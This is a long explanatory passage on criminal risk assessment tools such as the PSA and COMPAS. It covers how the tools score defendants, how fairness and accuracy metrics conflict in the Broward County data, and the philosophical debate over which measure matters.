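# Fairness and Accuracy Metrics in Criminal Risk Assessment, and the Critique That They Leave the Harms of Punishment Untouched

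## What criminal risk assessment tools are and how courts use them

A criminal risk assessment tool uses statistics to score a person's chance of being rearrested, being reconvicted or missing court. Judges see the scores when they decide whether to hold someone in jail before trial, and sometimes at sentencing. Prison staff, parole boards and probation officers have their own tools. The practice predates most of the debate about it. Baltimore has used a risk assessment tool for people awaiting trial since 1966, according to the Media Mobilizing Project, a campaign group that mapped the spread of the tools.

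*Risk Assessment Landscape*, from the US Justice Department's Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse, lists six points where agencies use risk assessment tools. At two of them, pretrial release and parole release, the scores bear directly on whether a person goes free. At the other four (jail, prison, parole supervision and probation), the scores mostly guide which classes and treatment a person gets, or how closely an officer supervises them.

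### How a tool is built

The designers first choose an outcome to predict. It has to be something that official databases hold, so the usual choices are a new arrest or a missed court date, although critics dispute how well arrests track crime. Next they collect a large number of past cases whose endings they know and look for facts about each person that went along with the outcome. The standard method is logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form:

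log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … 

Here p is the chance of the outcome, each x is a fact about the person (for example, 1 if there is a pending charge, 0 if not), and each b is a weight that the computer calculates to match the past cases as closely as possible. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio for that fact. An odds ratio of 2 for a pending charge would mean that people with a pending charge have twice the odds of rearrest of otherwise similar people without one.

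Designers then convert the weights into whole points that a clerk or a simple program can add up, and divide the range of totals into bands such as low, medium and high. Choosing the cutoffs is partly a value judgment, because a lower cutoff for "high risk" flags more of the people who will be rearrested and also more of those who won't. Finally, somebody attaches a recommendation to each band, such as release with no conditions or a weekly check-in.

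Most criminal risk assessment tools in use rely on older statistical methods, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). The only working example of advanced machine learning the review identified was at Pennsylvania's parole board, which has used a random forest, a method that pools the predictions of many decision trees.

### A few minutes in bail court

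Sam Doyle is a hypothetical 22-year-old defendant. Police arrest him for stealing tools from a garage. He was free awaiting trial on a shoplifting charge at the time. Last year he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, a minor offence. He missed one hearing in that case, so the judge issued a warrant. He has no other record.

Doyle's county uses the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed. Researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*; that organisation trains courts to use the tool. The PSA is free, and anyone can look up its formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its weights appear to be odds ratios from a logistic regression, rounded to the nearest whole number. (This is a shortcut, since the underlying equation adds up the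 logarithms of the odds ratios.)

A pretrial officer, who gathers information for the court, looks up Doyle's history. Under the rules in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), the officer may use only official adult records. Nothing that Doyle says about himself counts, and neither does anything on his juvenile record. The tool has nine factors, covering age, the current charge, past convictions, past missed hearings and past sentences to jail or prison. Race, sex, income and address are not among them. Software does the adding. With the point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), Doyle's results come out like this:

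| What the records show | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| All other factors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Reported result** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **no flag** |

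The 4 and the 5 are positions on a six-step scale, not percentages. Small changes in the record can change these scores. If Doyle were a year older, he would lose two points and his new-arrest score would drop from 5 to 4. If a court had dismissed the shoplifting charge a week before the arrest, the score would drop to 3. If he had hit the garage's owner on the way out, the violent charge would add two points to the last column and raise the violence flag. A "new arrest" includes a citation or summons and counts whether or not it leads to a conviction.

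The judge receives all three results. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) forbids courts to merge them into a single number and requires the officer to list Doyle's answer on every factor so that his lawyer can check the answers. The PSA contains no recommendation, so each place has to write its own in a grid that matches scores to conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* calls this grid the Release Conditions Matrix. The same scores, Doyle's 4 and 5, might therefore mean text-message reminders in one county and regular meetings with an officer in the next, depending on how local officials filled in the grid.

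Doyle then has a hearing. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts, along with prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers. The interviewees said hearings last from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often five minutes. The pretrial officer presents the scores, the prosecutor and the public defender each summarise the evidence and propose an outcome, and the judge rules. The judge can keep Doyle in jail, release him on conditions such as a curfew, an ankle monitor or a cash bond, or release him on his promise to return. The law presumes him innocent throughout. The judge is free to depart from the score, and what the tools achieve depends a good deal on how often judges do so.

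Most people who post bail in California use a commercial bond company, which typically charges 10 percent, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). If the judge set bail at $5,000, Doyle would pay the company $500 and generally not get it back, even if prosecutors never filed charges. If he couldn't raise the $500, he might well stay in jail until the case ended. Supporters of the tools want release to depend on risk instead of money.

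### Sentencing and COMPAS

Doyle's case will probably end without a trial, as more than 96 percent of criminal cases in California do. If he pleads guilty, a probation officer may write a report for the sentencing judge, and in some places that report includes a second kind of score.

The best-known tool at this stage is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of Northpointe, now equivant. It differs from the PSA most plainly in its inputs. The Justice Department's profile, the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, lists 137 items, a required interview and a completion time of about an hour. *Interview Questions*, a copy of the form that Livingston County, New York, printed in 2024, includes items on how many of a person's friends have ever been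 arrested, whether a parent went to jail or prison, and how often in the past year the person had barely enough money to get by. The person also marks how far they agree with statements such as "A hungry person has a right to steal."

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) separates risk scales, which predict general and violent reoffending, from descriptive scales on matters such as money problems or boredom, which help staff choose treatment. COMPAS reports results as deciles from 1 to 10. Usually 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

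A decile is a rank within a comparison group. If Doyle scores 7, about 30 percent of that group look riskier than he does and 60 percent look less risky. Northpointe compares this ranking to the way insurers price drivers. The score alone does not give a probability of rearrest. It also depends on which comparison group the agency has picked, since Northpointe offers samples from prison, jail and probation. The same answers could rank Doyle higher among people on probation than among prisoners.

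COMPAS is also more secret than the PSA. Equivant publishes little about how it turns answers into scores, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that outside researchers who tried to reconstruct the method found something close to a simple weighted sum. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a sentencing judge's use of COMPAS had denied him due process, because the company's secrecy kept him from challenging the tool's scientific validity and because the tool took his gender into account. In July 2016 the court held that judges may consider the scores if they come with warnings about their limits, as the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). Northpointe's own guide describes the tool as an aid to placement, supervision and case management, and does not include setting the length of a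 sentence among those uses.

### Parole

If the judge sends Doyle to prison, staff may score him again to decide which courses he should take. Later, a parole board may consider a score when deciding whether to release him early. In most states that use scores for parole, the board weighs the score alongside his disciplinary record, the views of victims and how he has spent his time in prison.

Louisiana went further with a 2024 law that allows only prisoners rated low risk by a tool named TIGER to go before the parole board. ProPublica and Verite News reported in April 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise have qualified for parole. In the law's first four and a half months, the board cancelled at least 70 prisoners' hearings because of their TIGER scores. Most of TIGER's factors concern the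 past, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, so a prisoner can do little to improve the rating. One of the tool's creators said it was meant to direct counselling and job training to the people most likely to return to prison.

By the newsrooms' later count, parole releases in the state fell from 858 in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office to 185 in his first two years. The score rule is only one cause. The same package of laws also required unanimous votes and a longer clean disciplinary record, and an earlier reform had already reduced the number of people eligible.

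### How widely courts use them

Estimates of adoption vary, largely because some researchers count counties and others count residents. In the latest national tally of pretrial tools, from 2022 data that Esthappan cites, eleven states used them statewide, and 228 counties used them in other states. Only twelve jurisdictions nationwide used them at the turn of the century. The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration*, an article on an earlier round of the same mapping project, reports that about a third of all counties used them. Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools* reports that over 60 percent of Americans live somewhere that uses one.

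These figures are consistent if populous counties adopt the tools more often, and a 2019 survey indicates that they do. For *The Prevalence of Local Criminal Justice Practices*, Lattimore, Tueller and colleagues surveyed officials in a representative sample of counties with at least 25,000 people. They estimated that 48 percent of these counties had pretrial risk assessment. Among counties with more than half a million people, 72 percent had it or were preparing it. The 48 percent estimate may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted a county as a user if any one of its officials said it was.

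The Judicial Council reports that all 58 of California's trial courts used pretrial tools in the year to June 2025. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide, and courts across the country run it hundreds of thousands of times a year. Academics discuss COMPAS far more, but it is little used at the bail stage. The Media Mobilizing Project found it in 11 counties with 4.3 million residents, compared with 56.3 million residents in places that use the PSA.

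Other countries use the tools mainly after conviction. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use OASys, and prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009. As Singh and Castillo (2026) describe in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, RisCanvi combines 43 facts about a prisoner, 20 fixed and 23 that can change, into a low, medium or high rating that informs decisions on parole and prison conditions. It counts a person as a recidivist only if they enter prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release, a stricter definition than most American tools use. The European Union's AI Act classes such systems as high-risk and requires them to meet standards of accuracy and robustness.

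### Two concerns

One concern is that the scores may be unfair to some racial groups. Research on the tools' fairness grew quickly after ProPublica published an investigation of racial bias in COMPAS in 2016 (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*). Much of that research compares error rates, or what a given score means, across racial groups and looks for ways to narrow the gaps.

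The other concern is what officials do to people once they have the scores. A high score can help keep someone locked up, and Nguyen and colleagues list some of the effects on others, including hardship and distress for families, and weaker social ties and deeper poverty in neighbourhoods where many residents are sent to prison. A tool could treat every group alike and still contribute to decisions that have these effects.

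Writers who press this second point often use two terms. The carceral state is the set of institutions and officials that police, prosecute, confine and supervise people. It includes probation offices and ankle monitors as well as prisons. An abolitionist, in this debate, is someone who wants to replace prisons and policing with other responses to harm, usually in stages. Many people share the second concern without being abolitionists. Doyle's public defender, for example, might think it wrong to jail him for two months over $500 but have no objection to prison for convicted people.

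## How accuracy and fairness are measured, and why the measures conflict

Researchers test a risk assessment tool by comparing its predictions with later arrest records. They split the people it scored into those it flagged as higher risk and those it didn't, then count how many in each group did and did not have a new arrest within a set period, such as two years. Nearly every measure of accuracy or fairness in this debate is calculated by adding and dividing these four counts, and much of the disagreement is about what to divide by.

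The best-known counts come from Broward County, Florida, which uses COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* starts from the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, which its reporters obtained through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a person as reoffending if a new offence within two years led to a jail booking, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They counted anyone who scored 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as flagged.

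These are their counts for the Black and white defendants with two years of records:

| | Flagged, new arrest (TP) | Flagged, no new arrest (FP) | Not flagged, new arrest (FN) | Not flagged, no new arrest (TN) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,369 | 805 | 532 | 990 | 3,696 |
| White defendants | 505 | 349 | 461 | 1,139 | 2,454 |

The letters stand for true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. A "positive" is a person the tool flagged, so a false positive is a flagged person who had no new arrest.

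*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the counts include too many people with a new arrest, because the reporters applied their two-year cutoff properly only to people without one. This inflates the base rates and predictive values below but should barely change the error rates.

### Measures of accuracy

Each measure in the next table comes straight from those counts.

| Measure | Formula | Black defendants | White defendants |
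|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 64% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 63% | 59% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 72% | 52% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 28% | 48% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 45% | 23% |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 59% | 35% |
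| AUC, using the flag alone | (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right. It is easy to understand but can badly mislead when the outcome is rare. ProPublica's counts for COMPAS's separate violence scale cover 6,454 people, of whom 736 had a new arrest for a violent crime. The scale's predictions were right for 70 percent of the 6,454. Labeling everyone low risk would have been right for 89 percent, but it would not have helped a judge distinguish between them. Of the 1,986 people the scale flagged, only 389, or 20 percent, had a new violent arrest.

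The AUC doesn't have this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest scored higher than a randomly chosen person without one, counting ties as half, so the clerk with the stamp would get 0.5, the same as guessing. The formula in the table treats COMPAS as if it had only two scores, but finer scores break some of the ties. ProPublica used a related statistic that also accounts for how soon people had a new arrest, and got 0.636 with the low, medium and high bands and 0.664 with the full ten-point scale. Northpointe's own study had reported 0.68. The company had also cited a rule of thumb that 0.70 or above is satisfactory, and both sides' figures fall a little short of that. Northpointe complained that ProPublica's calculation included people with less than two years of records. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the kind of model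 the reporters had used allows for records of different lengths.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, asked people with little or no expertise in criminal justice to predict which defendants would reoffend. COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than these people. A simple formula using only age and prior record did nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137 inputs. The developer objected, in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, that most of the 137 items help staff identify a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. That correction is fair, but it doesn't change the finding about how well the two-input formula predicts.

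The comparison with lay people has held up less well. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly identical results under similar conditions. In three other datasets, however, algorithms predicted better than people, especially when participants were not told after each guess whether they had been right. Judges rarely get that kind of feedback. Scientific American reported in 2020 that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results, but that both sides agreed neither people nor algorithms come close to perfect prediction.

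### Four ideas of equal treatment

A tool can be accurate overall and still work differently for different groups. Researchers have proposed many tests for this, most of which are variations on four ideas.

*Calibration* means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. In symbols, for every score s:

P(new arrest | score s, group A) = P(new arrest | score s, group B)

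Calibration has to hold at each of the ten COMPAS scores, so the four counts are too coarse to test it fully. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found in the Broward data that COMPAS was approximately calibrated between Black and white defendants. It was not calibrated between men and women. ProPublica found that 61 percent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with about 48 percent of women, so a judge who read the label the same way for both would overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, which Broward did not use. Some writers also require a calibrated score to equal the probability of the outcome, so that 30 percent of people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. COMPAS deciles are ranks, so only the looser definition can apply to them.

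*Predictive parity*, a cruder version of calibration, requires the same PPV in each group, so that a flag is correct equally often. A calibrated score can fail this test, because flagged people in one group may mostly score 9 or 10 while those in the other mostly score 5 or 6.

*Error rate parity*, which computer scientists often call equalized odds, requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. *Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. In Broward, the shares were 59 and 35 percent. Few people defend demographic parity for risk assessment. Chouldechova sets it aside as hard to justify, and the philosopher Hedden points out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that even a perfect predictor would fail it wherever base rates differ.

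### The dispute over COMPAS

In *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's May 2016 article on these data, Angwin, Larson and colleagues called COMPAS biased against Black people. Their main evidence was its error rates. Among defendants who had no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did, it had missed 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants.

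The choice of cutoff does not explain the gap. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as a flag, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. In Chouldechova's analysis, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7.

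That July, Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure. The company argued that what matters is how often a flag turns out to be right. By that measure COMPAS did about equally well for both groups, with a PPV of 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. If anything, the difference ran against ProPublica's claim of bias, since flagged Black defendants were arrested again slightly more often. ProPublica had published these percentages itself. Other researchers defended the company by showing that the scores were calibrated by race.

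Both sets of figures are correct, because Northpointe and ProPublica divided the same wrongly flagged defendants by different totals. Northpointe divided by everyone COMPAS flagged. The 805 Black defendants wrongly flagged were 37 percent of the 2,174 flagged, and the 349 white defendants wrongly flagged were 41 percent of 854, so the rate was slightly higher for white defendants. ProPublica divided by everyone who had no new arrest, which was 1,795 Black defendants and 1,488 white defendants. This gave rates of 45 percent and 23 percent, nearly twice as high for Black defendants.

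The two denominators suit people in different positions. A judge reading Sam Doyle's file knows his score but not what he will do, so the judge would want to know how often people with that score are arrested again. Doyle might care more about how often the tool flags people who stay out of trouble, if he is sure that he will.

### Why both sides could not be satisfied

Could a better tool have passed both tests? In general it could not, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who have a new arrest is pN, and the tool flags a share TPR of them, so:

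TP = TPR × p × N

PPV is the share of flags that are right. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate divides FP by the number of people with no new arrest, which is (1 − p)N. Putting the pieces together, N cancels out:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova published this equation with the equivalent term 1 − FNR in place of TPR. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only the base rate p can differ on the right-hand side, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

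For example, a tool could have a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups, which have 1,000 people each and base rates of 50 and 20 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 500 | 200 |
| New arrest and flagged (60% of the row above) | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged in total, if 60% of flags are right | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged with no new arrest | 200 | 80 |
| No new arrest | 500 | 800 |
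| **False positive rate** | **200/500 = 40%** | **80/800 = 10%** |

Flagged people in both groups go on to a new arrest at the same rate, and the tool catches the same share of those who are arrested again. But among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are wrongly flagged at four times the rate of those in the other group.

The Broward figures fit the same equation. The term p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, which by itself would make the Black false positive rate 1.6 times the white rate. The higher TPR for Black defendants multiplies that gap by 1.4, and their slightly higher PPV reduces it slightly. The result is the 1.9-fold gap that ProPublica reported.

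Chouldechova's theorem states that when base rates differ, a tool with equal PPVs cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The equation allows exceptions when base rates are equal or when the PPV is 1, of which perfect prediction is the extreme case. A PPV of 1 means the tool never flags anyone wrongly, so the false positive rate is zero for both groups.

Designers can still choose which measure to give up. If they lowered group A's false positive rate to 10 percent and kept the PPV at 0.6, the equation shows that the TPR would fall to 0.15, so the tool would flag only 75 of the 500 people with new arrests instead of 300. Chouldechova calculated that matching the white false positive rate in Broward, with equal PPVs, would mean missing about 70 percent of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, up from 28 percent. She thought it might be better, at least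 in some cases, to let the PPVs differ. A court could do this by setting a different cutoff for each group, but two people with the same score could then get different labels because of their race.

She also considered a court that uses the unadjusted tool, jailing every flagged person for 30 days and releasing everyone else. Among people with no new arrest, the average difference in time served between the groups is 30 days times the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants would spend 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants. Among people who did have a new arrest, the difference in false negative rates means Black defendants would spend 5.9 more days in jail. These gaps arise even though the tool approximately passes Northpointe's test.

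### The theorem for scores

Tools usually produce scores on a scale, and someone might hope that the conflict is only a side effect of squeezing them into two bands. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it is not. They treated each score as a probability and set three conditions:

- Within each group, the scores are calibrated in the strict sense, so that a share v of the people with score v have the outcome.
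- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

The last two conditions extend error rate parity to scores. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The reason takes only a few lines. Call the average score of people with the outcome y, and the average score of people without it x. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its base rate p, so p = py + (1 − p)x. Rearranged, this becomes:

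p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is too, so p must also be the same. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the division is undefined. In that case, everyone with the outcome scored 1 and everyone without it scored 0, so the prediction is perfect.

In a second theorem, Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions, for instance by giving everyone the same useless score, but they don't guarantee that a tool will do so.

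The proofs apply to any estimate of risk, including a judge's intuition, so they are no argument for going back to judgment without the tools. They also take the base rates as given. Ben Green, a critic of the tools, reads the proofs as a reason to look beyond the scores to the inequalities behind those rates and the decisions that follow.

### Which measure matters morally

If a tool cannot pass every test, it matters whether each test was really about fairness. Philosophers and lawyers have disagreed sharply over this.

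The legal scholar Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a version of ProPublica's measure. She starts by distinguishing what to believe from what to do. A doctor who learns that a live bat has been in a baby's house treats the baby for rabies, even though she almost certainly doesn't have it, because untreated rabies kills. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should find against John in a civil suit but acquit him in a criminal trial. The evidence determines what the doctor and juror should believe, but what they should do also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Hellman argues that predictive parity is about belief, because when it holds, a judge can know how far to trust a score without knowing the person's race. Fair treatment is about action, so she considers the balance between the two kinds of error a better guide to it.

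Hellman looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In Broward it was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the tool's errors tended towards jailing Black defendants and releasing white ones. She treats such a gap as a sign that something may be wrong, such as biased data or a tool that compounds an earlier injustice, but does not claim that the gap is itself unfair. Her remedy is greater accuracy, which can mean letting designers use race when they decide which facts to count. For example, if unstable housing predicted new arrests for white people but not for Black people, a tool that took race into account could stop counting it against Black people. She argues that American law permits more use of race in design than designers tend to assume.

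Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, thinks fairness depends on the risk cutoff for jailing someone, not on false positive rates. Suppose that jailing someone who would not have been arrested again does harm a, and releasing someone who is arrested again does harm b. In the simplest model, which Long offers only as an illustration, a judge should jail a person only when the chance of a new arrest is above a/(a + b). If the harms are equal, the cutoff is 50 percent. Chouldechova mentions estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and 15 times as harmful as a false positive, which would put the cutoff between 28 and 6 percent. The legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer would, if it applied to bail, put the cutoff at 91 percent. Statistics can't determine which cutoff is right. But once a court has chosen one, Long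 argues, fairness requires it to weigh the same harms in the same way for everyone.

This means calibration bears directly on action, contrary to Hellman. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80 percent chance of a new arrest for white defendants and a 60 percent chance for Black defendants. A judge who jailed everyone with an 8 would unknowingly apply a lower risk cutoff to Black defendants. Hellman's distinction seems too sharp here, because a judge with false beliefs about one group's risk will usually treat that group worse.

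Long uses an example of two classes to argue against false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. In both sections, 80 percent of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. She gives 10 Bs in Section 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 in Section 2, of which 4 are mistakes. The false positive rate, meaning the share of A papers that get a B, is therefore 10 percent (2/20) in Section 1 and 40 percent (4/10) in Section 2. Filbert, who wrote an A paper in Section 2 and got a B, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded him in the same way there. Long concludes that Filbert has no complaint of unfairness between groups,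 since belonging to the other group would not have helped him.

The story is persuasive about class sections but less so about race. Filbert's paper would have been the same in either section, but a Black defendant can reasonably ask whether the same conduct would have left him with a shorter arrest record if he were white. If so, he has a reason to prefer the other group. Long partly anticipates this objection. He accepts that biased policing may make COMPAS a miscalibrated measure of actual crime, and says people should correct that fault directly. The disagreement then depends on how well arrests track crime, which cannot be calculated from the four counts.

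In another argument, which is harder to answer, Long imagines a county that uses the same scores to give cash to people at high risk of a new arrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher cutoff for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same score got paid. He suggests that error rate parity seemed to help Black defendants in Broward only because being flagged there led to something bad. He also rejects the analogy with a lottery. Giving harmless people equal odds would be fair if officials knew exactly who was harmless and still had to turn some of them away, but judges want a score because they don't know who is harmless.

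Hedden goes further, with an example in which nobody could suspect prejudice. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The algorithm reads the label, reports it as the risk score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4. If the coins land as often as their labels predict, each room ends up with 10 heads out of 20, so the base rates are equal. The results still differ:

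| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 | 6/10 |
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |

Hedden checks eleven proposed criteria of fairness, and this algorithm satisfies only calibration. It violates the other ten, including Hellman's ratio, but only because room A has more clear cases, meaning coins whose chance of heads is far from 0.5, and that difference is harmless. Because nobody could make a fairer or more accurate prediction from these coins, Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

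Hedden qualifies that conclusion by granting that race, unlike a room, affects the facts that go into a score, and that a failed test can still be evidence of unfairness. This leaves him closer to Hellman than their main claims suggest, because she too regards unequal errors as a warning sign. A group of critics replied that people are not coins. They accept that the criteria are not necessary for every system, but in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute they argue that some may be necessary for systems in wide use today. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a principle that could support them, which is that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal statistical prospects of benefit or harm. This principle favours equal error rates if jailing someone is justified by whether the person really would offend, and calibration if it is justified by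 the risk that a judge can see at the time.

Calibration also has a weakness, because it requires very little. Suppose a tool ignored everything known about the individuals in the two groups of 1,000 and gave everyone in group A a score of 50 percent and everyone in group B a score of 20 percent. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a court with a cutoff of 40 percent would jail all of group A and none of group B. In *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, a summary of two talks, the statistician Sharad Goel called calibration generally desirable but little guarantee of equitable decisions. He also warned that forcing error rates to match can hurt the groups it is meant to protect. Long and Hedden agree that calibration is not enough. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker condition, called Spanning, that keeps some of calibration's useful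 properties and can hold alongside error rate parity outside trivial cases. Spanning reduces the mathematical conflict but leaves open whether a judge should accept the weaker guarantee.

All these tests are comparative, meaning they measure how one group fares against another. A court could jail twice as many people the next year and still pass any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also covers non-comparative complaints, which would stand even if everyone else fared just as badly. For example, a defendant jailed on a well-calibrated score might say that nobody should lose their liberty over a prediction. Long, who strongly defends calibration, has some sympathy with that complaint. He ends his paper by suggesting that abolishing most pretrial detention is probably the fairest option.

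## The case for testing and improving the tools

Those who want better tools start from the fact that judges in every bail court have to guess who will return to court and who will be arrested again. People like Sam Doyle go home or to jail based on that guess. Judges would have few predictions left to make if courts abolished most pretrial detention, as Long suggests, but until then they have to keep guessing. Singh and Castillo study Catalan prisons, where the law requires a risk assessment before a prisoner's final release. They concede that working within that law reinforces the prison system, but they think fixing the tools is urgent because the scores shape prisoners' lives in the meantime.

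On this view a tool's rival is the unaided judge, so a flawed score may still be worth having.

### How well judges predict

Judges differ a great deal in how they treat similar people. In the data behind *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), some judges released more than 90 percent of defendants without bail and others only 50 percent. Young defendants who had missed court at least four times were released about as often as older defendants who had missed it once, even though the older group was low risk. The researchers estimated that a points rule releasing everyone with a score below 10.5 would raise the share released without bail from 69 to 84 percent, and the share missing court only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent. For nearly every judge, they found a version of the rule that would have released more people and led to fewer missed court dates.

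In New York City, too, a defendant's chance of detention depends partly on the judge. Law360's *Study Shows NYC Judges Who Are More Likely To Incarcerate* describes an analysis of over 48,000 cases from 2020 to mid-2022. After adjusting for 16 other factors, the analysis identified fourteen judges whose defendants were substantially more likely to be detained.

Judges in the city release white defendants more often than Black defendants, which could in principle reflect a difference in risk. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate each group's average risk, including the risk of people whom judges had jailed. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions, meaning that Black and white defendants of equal risk were released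 at different rates.

People can also check a formula in ways they cannot check a judge. Anyone with the PSA's point table can see how much Doyle's age raised his score, and can argue that youth should count for less. A judge who jails him may not know how much his age affected the decision. Comparing judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions can also reveal judges' habits. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports that judges give too much weight to the current charge and too little to the prior record.

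In a theoretical model, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues found that algorithms reduce discrimination compared with having people make every decision, as long as regulators can see how the algorithms work. The PSA comes close to meeting that condition, but COMPAS does not.

### The New York bail simulation

The best-known evidence for this position comes from a study of New York City's bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning algorithm on the city's past cases and estimated what would have happened if it had decided who went to jail. Their main measure of "crime" was failure to appear in court, so the headline results mostly concern missed hearings.

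Court records show how defendants behaved only if they were released. If a judge jailed someone, nobody knows whether that person would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They could assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar records, but the judge may have seen something the records leave out, such as a defendant's manner in court or a relative who came to vouch for him.

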